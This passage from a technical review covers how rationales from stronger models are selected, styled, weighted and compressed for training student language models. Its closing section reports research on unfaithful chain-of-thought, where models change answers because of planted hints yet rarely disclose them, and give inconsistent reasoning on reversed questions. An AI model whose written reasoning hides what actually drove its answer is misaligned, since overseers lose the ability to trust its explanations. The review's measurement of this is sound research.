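Choosing by the ratio did about as well as knowing the best generator in advance. Discarding wrong answers first did not improve the results. But selection can't make up for too little data if the student needs a lot of it. Llama-3.1-8B did far better with 55,000 unselected traces than with the best 5,000.

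Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, argue that neither likelihood nor the ratio directly measures how well a student can learn from a trace. They estimate how fast the student's loss would fall at the start of training by dividing the squared size of the gradient by the loss. For a single token to which the student assigns probability p, this is roughly (1 − p)² / (−log p). The result is 0.01 when p is 99%, 0.41 at 30% and 0.14 at 0.1%, so this measure is also low for both very likely and very unlikely tokens. Maximizing it alone would put all the weight on a single trace, so their method also penalizes moving far from the full set. They report better results than with other selection methods.

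*Context-CoT* (2026) first filters rationales for correctness, then combines two scores. One measures how evenly the difficulty is spread over the steps, and the other measures how much the rationale reduces the student's uncertainty about the answer. The second score, like probabilistic anchoring, can be high for a rationale that reveals the answer.

### Testing the wording alone

*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) keeps the paraphrasing experiment's idea of familiarity but measures it differently. A student can give low perplexity to text it would hardly ever write, such as repetitive prose, because each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. The paper instead uses self-aligned perplexity, which is computed with one of the student's own responses to a different question in the prompt as an example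 of style. The student then assigns a lower probability to candidates in another style.

On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 62.7% after training on step-by-step solutions and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Choosing the set with the lower plain perplexity would have selected Claude's answers (1.96 against 2.09), while choosing the set with the lower self-aligned perplexity would have selected the step-by-step solutions (2.26 against 2.45).

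Using 50 examples to choose a source for each task raised average accuracy only slightly, to 64.2%, compared with 63.5% for always using the best single source and 63.0% for the average source. The effect varied by task. Depending on the source, Qwen2.5-7B scored from 33.9% to 45.7% on a test of using software tools, but its scores on GSM8K differed by less than two points. Ren and colleagues found that if training on 1,000 examples instead of 100 raises accuracy by less than 2%, the choice of source makes almost no difference.

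These results favor familiarity more than those of Yang and colleagues do, probably because the candidates were more alike. The generators were given the correct answers and up to three attempts, so most of their responses were right. All three students were instruction-tuned. A base model used as the student has no settled style, so its example response would depend on the exemplars in the prompt.

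Another test takes even less compute and doesn't need any rationales. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask each generator to rephrase the same questions in at most 100 tokens, then measure the untrained student's average surprisal on the rephrased questions, which they call the rephrasing loss. When they trained a student on 1,000 solutions from each generator, the generators with higher rephrasing losses gave worse results.

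Since every generator restates the same question, a generator can't score better by leaving out the difficult parts of a solution. The test also uses far fewer tokens. Traces in the study by Yang and colleagues averaged about 8,900 tokens, so 200 of them come to 1.8 million tokens per generator, compared with 20,000 for 200 rephrased questions. But the rephrasing loss doesn't measure whether a generator reasons well, and a generator that copied every question word for word would get an excellent score. The test is therefore best for choosing between generators already known to be accurate.

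Between 45% and 77% of the traces selected using the rank-surprisal ratio came from QwQ-32B, which Jin and colleagues also chose for their medical questions using the rephrasing loss.

### Rationales the student can reach

An average over the whole text can hide the step that is hard for the student. Suppose the student answers the grapes question with "Grapes are fruit. Fruit belongs in a basket." A good correction keeps the first sentence and replaces the second with something like "But the shopper is still in the store and needs something to carry them in." The hard step is switching from the basket to what the shopper needs, and "grocery cart" is easy to predict after that.

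Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, score only this part. Their method has three steps:

1. The student attempts each problem five times. The developer records how often it fails and whether it keeps giving the same wrong answer.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads one wrong attempt and writes five corrections. Its prompt depends on the kind of failure. For a repeated wrong answer it asks for several ways out of the misconception, for scattered answers a complete method, and for occasional slips a minimal repair.
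3. Among the corrections with the right answer, the developer keeps the one whose first eight sentences after the error have the highest average log-probability under the student.

Choosing the most likely text is safer here than in a general comparison, because every candidate starts where the student went wrong and so contains something it needs to learn. These are averages over five math tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

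| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ordinary solutions | 75.9% |
| Corrections, chosen at random from the correct ones | 76.6% |
| Corrections, scored over their whole length | 77.3% |
| Corrections, scored over the first eight sentences | 79.0% |
| Same scoring, but one prompt for every kind of failure | 72.9% |

The tailored prompts contributed more than the scoring. Without them, scoring the first eight sentences beat scoring the whole correction by only half a point. On a second student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the full method beat a random choice by one point. In 90% of the training examples, the input also contained the student's wrong attempt, so the student was partly learning to correct mistakes rather than to solve problems from the beginning. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also builds training traces by revising and repairing the student's own attempts, for questions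 that require combining several pieces of evidence.

### A strong model's content in the student's style

Selection can't help if all the available rationales suit the student poorly. Another option is to combine the strong model's content with the student's style.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, have two models take turns writing each trace. The student, Qwen3-8B, writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and GPT-OSS-120B writes the parts that solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time. A small classifier then finds the point where the text changes from style to substance or back, deletes everything after it and hands over to the other model. The student writes the final answer. The researchers trained on 80,000 programming questions for each version:

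| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 41.3% | 8.7% |
| Student alone, best of five attempts | 54.6% | 18.3% |
| Student alone, with a reference answer in view | 51.5% | 14.2% |
| Both models in turns | 62.9% | 25.4% |

Only the mixed traces improved the student on both tests. But the student, Qwen3-8B, was already a reasoning model with its own developed style. Huang and colleagues say that learning a new style is usually harmless for a base model, so the method may help base models less. Yang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since all five of their students were base models and still did poorly with traces from the GPT-OSS models.

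*Learning What to Imitate* blends the two models at every token. The next token comes from the distribution

(1 − α) · student + α · stronger model

where α rises with the student's uncertainty. The student therefore has most influence where it is confident, which avoids many of the confident conflicts. In the version used to write training traces, α is the fourth root of the student's entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. An entropy of only 0.06 already gives α = 0.5, so the stronger model still has a large say.

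Averaged over three runs, Qwen3-1.7B scored 69.4% on MATH500 after training on the stronger model's traces, 70.6% after training on its own, and 71.0% after training on the blend. On an instruction-following test, the scores were 38.8%, 41.7% and 41.5%, in the same order. Blending was clearly better than training on the stronger model's traces, but hardly better than self-generation.

When a provider hides its model's reasoning, neither kind of mixing is possible, because both need the strong model to continue a partial trace. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) keeps the strong model's answer and has another model write reasoning that leads to it. This is answer-shown generation with a generator trained for the task. Wang fine-tuned a Qwen model to restore the reasoning removed from 10,000 Qwen3.8-Max conversations. Wang also trained a second model to distinguish restored reasoning from the original,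 then trained the two models against each other for five rounds.

The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which trained on 5,000 examples from coding sessions:

| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Written in Qwen's style | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| Written by an earlier method | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7% | 6.6% |
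| Written in Qwen's style | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.1% | 60.1% |

The first two rows have the same questions and answers, so the difference must come from the reasoning or from chance. Chance is a real possibility because each result comes from a single run, and the gain on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning also swung widely on that test, scoring 66.5% partway through training, then 33.5%, then 64.6% at the end. When it scored 66.5%, it was ten points ahead of the student trained on rewritten reasoning. The rewritten-reasoning student's lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints. Wang offers the rewritten traces as a service, and so has an interest in the result.

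Wang suggests that the student learns more easily from its own family's style, but the third row shows that this can't be enough. The student did much worse with Qwen3.8-Max's traces, which are in the genuine family style. That row doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, though, because Qwen3.8-Max's answers were different too. There is also some doubt about the first row, because its Fable 5 data came from a public collection. Wang treats the reasoning in that data as the model's own, but also says that the strongest models now return at most a short summary. If the collection contains summaries, the experiment compared full reasoning with condensed reasoning, and style may have had little effect on the result.

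### On-policy distillation

All these methods produce a fixed set of texts, so the student only practices continuing the openings those texts contain. If it makes an early mistake that never occurs in them, it has had no practice recovering from it. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes the rationale itself, and a stronger model only scores each token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, uses the reverse KL divergence as the loss. Let p be the student's next-token distribution and q the stronger model's. For a text r that the student has written, the penalty on token t is

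log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log q(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

and its average over the student's own texts is KL(p ‖ q). Suppose the student starts its answer to the grapes question with "fruit basket". If it gave "fruit" a probability of 0.60 and the stronger model gives it 0.05, the penalty is log(0.60 / 0.05) = 2.5. For "basket" the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, because almost any model expects "basket" after "fruit" here, and the penalty is only 0.05. Training therefore corrects the token where the answer went wrong. A reward for the final answer would show only that something in the text was wrong.

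The post gives these figures from the developers of Qwen3, who tried two ways of continuing after ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's responses to 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute than further fine-tuning would have, depending on whether the developer already has the stronger model's traces. This estimate relies on an extrapolation that fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

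Both experiments began with ordinary fine-tuning on written traces, because a method of reasoning that the student never tries can't be reinforced. The student is scored only on the tokens it produces.

The balance between familiar and new matters here as well. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two scoring models of similar ability. It learned more from the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. In another test, a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reinforcement learning was scored by a larger, slightly better model from the same family. The larger model had nothing new to teach, and the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, just as it did when its own earlier version did the scoring. They also found that the scores become less reliable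 towards the end of long traces. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence that on-policy self-distillation can do harm, using long traces from five reasoning models.

On-policy distillation also leaves the developer without a dataset of rationales. The developer can save the student's texts, but many of these attempts are wrong, and the student learned from the probabilities that the stronger model assigned to their tokens. The developer can't read 400 of these lists of probabilities to estimate the share of false positives, and can't remove the bad ones or reuse them for a different student. The basic method also doesn't check the final answer, so it doesn't penalize mistakes to which the stronger model assigns a high probability. It rules out most closed models, because it needs the stronger model's probability for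 each token of the student's text.

A developer who needs readable rationales can have the student write them after this training, then filter them like any other self-generated set.

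## Fine-tuning on the rationales

Once the rationales are finished, a developer has to decide where to put each one in the training text and how heavily to weight it. These choices determine what the student model has to write at inference time, and sometimes whether the rationales help.

### Three formats and their losses

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, usually the average surprisal of the output tokens. Let s(r | x) be the average surprisal of the rationale's tokens given the question, and let n_r and n_y be the numbers of tokens in the rationale and the answer. If the rationale comes first, the student trains on a single text and the loss is

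L = [n_r · s(r | x) + n_y · s(y | x, r)] / (n_r + n_y)

If the answer comes first and the explanation follows, it is

L = [n_y · s(y | x) + n_r · s(r | x, y)] / (n_y + n_r)

A third format treats the answer and the rationale as separate tasks. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, put a tag before each question that calls for either a label or a rationale, and added the two losses:

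L = s(y | x, label tag) + λ · s(r | x, rationale tag)

The number λ sets how much the rationale counts.

| Format | What the student must write at test time |
|---|---|
| Rationale, then answer | The whole rationale, then the answer |
| Answer, then explanation | The answer, after which it can stop |
| Separate losses | The answer alone, or a rationale if the tag calls for one |

When the rationale and answer form a single text, every token has the same weight in the loss. If the rationale for the grapes question has 27 tokens and "grocery cart" has 3, the answer gets 10% of the weight. With a reasoning trace of 8,900 tokens, it gets 0.03%. The low weight does little harm when the rationale comes first, because a good rationale makes the answer easy to predict. It matters more when the answer comes first, because the student has to learn to choose an answer from the question alone. With separate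 losses and λ = 1, the answer has half the weight however long the rationale is.

Hsieh and colleagues compared these choices on a T5 model with 220 million parameters. They generated rationales with PaLM and the much smaller GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model, using few-shot prompts with about ten exemplars for both.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI (harder inference) | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP (math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
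| Answers alone | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| PaLM's rationales, then answers | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| PaLM's rationales, separate losses | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-NeoX's rationales, separate losses | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |

Few-shot rationales from a base model helped on all four datasets, though only the gain on ANLI was much more than a point. Putting the same PaLM rationales before the answers made almost no difference, and lowered the score on CommonsenseQA.

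### Keeping the answer from being swamped

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with larger students, which were instruction-tuned Qwen1.5 models. The tasks, all in Chinese, included reading comprehension and judging a writer's stance. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial instruction-tuned model, was given the answer to each example and wrote the rationale.

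They tested two ways of training on answers and rationales separately. "Mix" puts both kinds of example in the same batch and averages the loss over all the tokens, so long rationales still dominate. "Align" averages the answer tokens and the rationale tokens separately and then adds the two results. The table gives average accuracy over five tasks and three runs:

| Training | 0.5B student | 7B student | 32B student |
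|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rationale, then answer | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Answer, then explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Mix | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Align | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Only Align beat training on answers alone at every student size, and its gain was below half a point for the two larger students. Mix uses the same kinds of text, so most of the difference between the two methods probably comes from how they weight answers and rationales, and equal weights worked best.

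Even the students trained with Align did worse when they wrote a rationale before answering. Shi and colleagues examined 400 questions that the 7B student got wrong with a rationale and right without one. Most errors came from misreading the text, and few came from faulty logic. These tasks often depend on one key phrase, and a rationale that goes through the whole passage gives a small model more chances to misread something.

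Align also helped on types of task left out of training. Compared with training on answers alone, it raised the 0.5B student's score on stance detection from 44.5% to 51.0% and the 7B student's scores on four tasks by 0.5 to 2.4 points. On two of these four tasks, the 7B student slightly outscored a 72B model that had not had this training. On one of the two, reading comprehension, the 7B student trained on answers alone also outscored the 72B model.

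### When rationales hurt

The broadest evidence of harm comes from Zhu and colleagues, who devised the mix-of-task prompt. For each of 18 tasks, they trained one version of the base model LLaMA-2-7B to give a rationale before the answer and another to give only the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the answer and had up to ten tries per question. At test time, each trained model answered every question ten times, and the researchers scored its most common answer.

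Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 points on all four math sets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K. A student trained on bare answers has to do all the arithmetic in a word problem before it writes anything, so writing out the steps helps greatly. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, which involves few steps.

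When the researchers replaced the rationales for three of the tasks with meaningless placeholder tokens, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the extra text itself was not the cause. They also read 100 answers that the student got wrong with rationales and right without them. In 75, the rationale was illogical or missed the point. For example, given a news story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference, the student wrote about the company's decisions and classified the story as business instead of science and technology. Another 23 rationales only restated the question.

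Poor training rationales could explain some of this. With ten tries at a two-option question, guessing nearly always produces a correct answer at least once, and the rationale attached to it passes the answer check. GPT-4o rated 359 of 360 sampled rationales helpful, but Wang and colleagues had found it unreliable at detecting false positives in mathematics. However, rationales from two stronger instruction-tuned models also lowered performance on some tasks. Training settings matter too. After a search over learning rates and training lengths, the drop on QQP shrank to 4.7 points.

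These results conflict less with those of Shi and colleagues than they appear to. Both studies found that putting the rationale first often hurts on language-understanding tasks, and Zhu and colleagues did not test separate losses. A student trained with separate losses can answer without first writing a rationale, so a mistake in a rationale can't lead it to the wrong answer. In multi-step math, the student needs to write out the steps, and it loses most of the benefit if it answers directly. The T5 results on SVAMP are a poor guide here. In an example from Hsieh and colleagues, the target answer is the unevaluated expression (11 × 15) − 16, so the student doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

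### Confidence and calibration

A student is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of the ten samples that gave the chosen answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

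ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a student gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 right (70%), and gives 40 answers with 70% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Fine-tuning tends to make models overconfident. Training on rationales reduced this overconfidence on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where rationales helped most, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.51 after training on answers alone and 0.06 after training on rationales.

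Much of this improvement follows directly from higher accuracy. If a student is certain of every answer, its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy, so getting more answers right lowers the error automatically. Across the 18 tasks, the two changes had a correlation of 0.97 and fitted the line

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × gain in accuracy + 0.046

On this line, calibration still improves when accuracy falls by up to six points, which is why calibration could improve on more tasks than accuracy did.

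### Predicting the gain

Rationales helped most on the tasks where students trained on answers alone were least accurate. The correlation between that accuracy and the gain from rationales was −0.93. Part of this is automatic, since a student that is already right 95% of the time can't gain more than five percentage points.

A cheaper predictor is the length of the rationales that the base model writes from a mix-of-task prompt, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the gain. Zhu and colleagues fitted this rule:

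gain in accuracy = 0.0029 × average length − 0.5567

The paper gives no unit for the rule, but its other figures suggest that it measures length in characters. If the base model's rationales for a new task average 250 characters, the predicted gain is 0.0029 × 250 − 0.5567 = 0.168, or about 17 points. At 150 characters the rule predicts a loss of 12 points, and the break-even length is about 192 characters.

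This rule is only a rough guide. A correlation of 0.71 means that length accounts for about half of the variation between tasks, and the four math sets probably influence the line heavily. The researchers checked the rule on just two more datasets. Its numbers also come from LLaMA-2. A recent base model that has seen reasoning traces in mid-training may write long rationales for every task, in which case the rule would predict a gain on all of them. A developer with a newer model can instead train on a small sample in both formats and compare the results.

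### Exemplars and the number of rationales

The training text can also include the exemplars from the few-shot prompt. In STaR, this raised GPT-J's CommonsenseQA score by about eight points. Zelikman and colleagues recommend including them for at least part of the training, but expect the effect to vary with the dataset and model size. When they stopped using the exemplars after the first round, GPT-J gradually became worse at explaining answers it had been shown.

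A student trained only on texts with exemplars may depend on them at test time. Huang and colleagues got better results from PaLM by mixing texts with and without exemplars than by always including them, so a mixture is a reasonable default.

There is less direct evidence on how many rationales each question should have. Bansal and colleagues found that student models did better in mathematics when trained on several distinct solutions per problem than on one. All five student models in Yang and colleagues' comparison scored higher with eleven unselected traces per problem than with one chosen at random, but the larger set also contained eleven times as much text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that several rationales per question may limit overconfidence, though they did not test this. A fifth rationale for the grapes question would probably repeat the earlier point that a cart holds groceries.

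### Full or compressed traces

Rationales from reasoning models can be far longer than a question seems to need. On CommonsenseQA, traces from Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 6,400 characters, roughly 60 times as long as the two-sentence rationale about the shopper. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested whether a model would learn as much from shorter versions.

They collected about 280,000 correct traces from each of two reasoning models, on math, science, medicine and everyday knowledge. Two instruction-tuned models then rewrote the traces, keeping only the essential steps. The CommonsenseQA traces shrank to about 860 characters with Llama-3.3-70B and 560 with Ministral-3-14B. The table shows students' overall accuracy after training on Qwen3.5-397B's traces with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters:

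| Student | Full traces | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student, with either generator and with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The compressed sets had 12–30% as many training tokens, and students trained on them wrote reasoning that was 3 to 19 times shorter. Griot and colleagues trained for one pass over each set, so they did not test whether using the saved computation to train on more questions would close the accuracy gap.

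Llama-3.1-8B was an exception in mathematics, where compressed traces worked better (58.1% against 45.8% with LoRA). After training on full traces, it often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before giving an answer. Compression hurt performance most in medicine, where a trace contains many facts and little repetition.

Truncating each trace to the length of its compressed version was clearly worse than compression for Llama-3.1-8B and about as good as Ministral's compression for the 9B student. The 9B student trained on the truncated traces also wrote about twice as much at test time. Training on answers alone sometimes failed completely under full fine-tuning. The two Qwen students wrote until they hit the token limit on nearly every question, so those scores reflect the training setup more than the value of reasoning.

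### Students that can already reason

Fine-tuning can also damage the existing skills of a student that is already a reasoning model. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) used language models to extract technical problems, their solutions and the reasons for those solutions from research papers. They trained two reasoning models to generate a solution to each problem, either directly or after giving the reasons, then used reinforcement learning. GPT-5 then compared solutions to 156 new problems.

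Qwen3-32B gave the better solution on 63% of the problems when fine-tuned with the reasons, compared with 21% for the version fine-tuned without them. Including the reasons also raised its average score for technical detail from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 10. But the model had scored 4.5 before any fine-tuning on this data, so the reasons made up for only part of the decline. The other model, a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, showed no significant change. An audit found that only 74% of the reasons in the collection were really the justification the paper gave.

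A stronger challenge to training on full reasoning comes from Kopiczko and colleagues, whose students trained on a stronger model's actions without any reasoning but still reasoned in use. Their loss is the usual one plus the penalty for drift:

L = average surprisal of the stronger model's actions + average KL(initial student ‖ current student)

They compute the penalty on the student's own earlier responses to unrelated math and chat prompts. The table shows the share of tasks completed after training on Qwen3.6-27B's work:

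| Training target | Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench | Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Actions only | 17.9% | 25.4% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Full reasoning and actions | 29.2% | 27.8% | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Short summaries and actions | 34.5% | 29.8% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Training on actions alone more than doubled every score, so the students didn't need rationales for much of what they learned. Full reasoning was clearly better than actions alone in two of the four columns. Summaries had the highest average in all four, though their lead over full reasoning was statistically significant only for Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench.

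The summaries came after the empty reasoning space, just before the action. Placing the same summaries inside that space lowered Qwen3-4B's AppWorld score from 34.5% to 23.4%, probably because the student then learned to reason in one or two sentences. When the summaries were outside the space, the student never wrote one at test time, so the benefit must have come from training on them.

The researchers also had Qwen3.6-27B explain each action afterwards without seeing the original reasoning, which is a form of answer-shown generation. Fine-tuning on the actions with these explanations gave a score of 29.0% and achieved about two thirds of the improvement that the real summaries gave over actions alone. An explanation can therefore be useful for training even if it played no part in choosing the action.

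Together with the results for Align, this suggests that a rationale can teach a student both how to reason and why a particular answer fits. Qwen3-4B could already reason, and a short statement of why each action made sense was enough to improve its choices. Students trained with Align also benefited from rationales, though they did not write any at test time.

A base student has no settled way of reasoning, so the rationales have to teach it one. In the compression experiment, the base students trained on answers alone answered without reasoning at test time and scored 7 to 14 points lower than those trained on full traces. Kopiczko and colleagues trained no base students, so their results do not justify leaving reasoning out of a base model's training text.

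## Whether the rationales are faithful

After-the-fact explanations can be useful training text. But many developers also want to read a student's rationales to learn why it gives its answers, and this requires the rationales to be faithful.

### Three separate questions

A rationale in a training set involves two models, the generator that wrote it and the student that learns from it. It therefore raises several questions:

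| Question | What it concerns | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rationale reflect what determined the generator's answer? | The generator | Change the input and see whether the generator's answers change as the rationale implies |
| Does the rationale validly support the label? | The text alone | Check the steps, as in filtering |
| Does the student depend on the rationales it writes? | The student after fine-tuning | Change the student's rationale and see whether its answer changes |

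A student model's rationales can differ in faithfulness from the generator's rationales it was trained on. If the generator's rationales are valid but unfaithful, the student could still learn to use the written steps to reach its answers. Even if the generator's rationales are perfectly faithful, the student has different parameters after fine-tuning and may learn to write the same sentences while choosing its answers in some other way.

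### When the generator was shown the answer

In answer-shown generation, the generator made no decision that the rationale could faithfully explain. The label "grocery cart" came from the people who built CommonsenseQA, and the generator has no record of their reasoning. The true reason its text ends in "grocery cart" is that the prompt marks this option as correct, and a student that never sees the mark can't use that reason. The human explanations in e-SNLI have the same limitation, because the crowd workers saw the labels before they wrote.

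Researchers also deliberately produce examples of unfaithful reasoning by showing a model the answer before it writes the rationale. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) builds a set of post-hoc rationales, which justify an answer already fixed, using a prompt that states the correct answer and asks for convincing steps leading to it.

The generator might have chosen "grocery cart" without seeing the label, for the reasons it gives. Some evidence for this comes from *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which instruction-tuned and reasoning models that can read images explained why people had found a picture persuasive or unpersuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". The rationales that the models wrote with the label in view were 91.6% similar in meaning to independently generated ones. But this score compares general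 content, so two rationales about a kitchen with a coffee machine would probably score high even if they gave different reasons. The score is also an average, so it is weak evidence about the questions a generator would have got wrong, which are the only ones for which STaR used hints.

For answer-shown rationales, a developer can therefore still ask whether the text is valid and how the student model uses it. Lee and colleagues showed the label to the model that wrote the rationales. In samples of their training data, 98–100% of the rationales supported the label, but only 80–86% described the image accurately. The true share of accurate descriptions is probably somewhat higher, because the judge was a language model that tended to be stricter than people.

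### Cutting the rationale short or inserting an error

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced two influential tests of dependence. For the restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20% tip, a student writes that the entrees cost $80, the food costs $90 in all, and the tip brings the total to $108.

1. Cut the rationale after the first step and make the student answer immediately. If it still answers $108, it did not need to write the other steps.
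2. Restore the rationale, change $80 to $60 and let the student continue from there. If it relies on what it has written, it should now reach $84. If it answers $108, it ignored the false figure.

Over many questions, the share of answers that change shows how much the student depends on its rationales.

Neither result is conclusive for a single question. If the student still answers $108, it may have done the same steps internally, or corrected the error without writing the correction down. If its answer changes, it clearly uses the text, but something missing from the text may also have influenced the answer.

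*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models, and that models varied widely in how much they relied on it. It also describes later work that attributes the difference to the task and the training instead of size. In that work, models relied more on their written steps when a problem needed more computation and when they had training in reasoning, while larger models without such training often bypassed the steps. A student will probably answer "grocery cart" regardless of its rationale, because the question is easy to answer in one step.

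In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open models using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into features that researchers can treat as concepts. They ran each model with and without reasoning and identified the concepts active in both runs. Removing these shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of other active concepts, so the reasoning and the direct answer did share concepts that mattered. But the rationales did not always mention these concepts, and a large overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of a large effect. The method also covers only questions that a model answers the same way with and without reasoning.

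### Adding a misleading cue

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful rationales in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a biasing cue to questions and checked whether the rationale mentioned it. *CRoS* (2026) gives a current version of the test:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a cue that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer.
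4. Count how often the rationale in these cases acknowledges the cue's influence.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". Suppose this cue makes a model change its answer to the grapes question from "grocery cart" to "fruit basket", and the model explains that grapes are fruit and fruit belongs in a basket. The rationale is unfaithful because it leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer. If 30 of 100 answers switch and six of those 30 rationales mention the professor, the model scores 20%.

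Reasoning models have done badly on this test. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint. The models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases.

The same thing can happen when a cue points to the right answer, and then the rationale passes an answer check. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* collects such cases by adding a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer to questions that a model had got wrong. The paper excludes rationales that refer to the suggestion, of which there were only three. A few-shot prompt can contain a cue by accident, for instance if the answer to every exemplar is (b).

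The cue test detects only the influence of the cue the researcher planted. It also becomes less informative as models get better at ignoring misleading cues, because fewer answers change.

### Reversing the question

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked models yes-or-no comparison questions, then swapped the two things compared and asked again. One question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. By the same logic, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. It answered no 198 times out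 of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the reversed one.

The researchers gave each model 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points less accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Type | Unfaithful pairs |
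|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction-tuned | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Instruction-tuned | 7.42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Instruction-tuned | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | Reasoning | 0.04% |

The base model, Llama 3.1 70B, also produced unfaithful rationales, which is the result most relevant to few-shot generation. It had no training that rewards models for pleasing people, which some researchers blame for unfaithful rationales. It produced them slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did, though the two come from different Llama releases.

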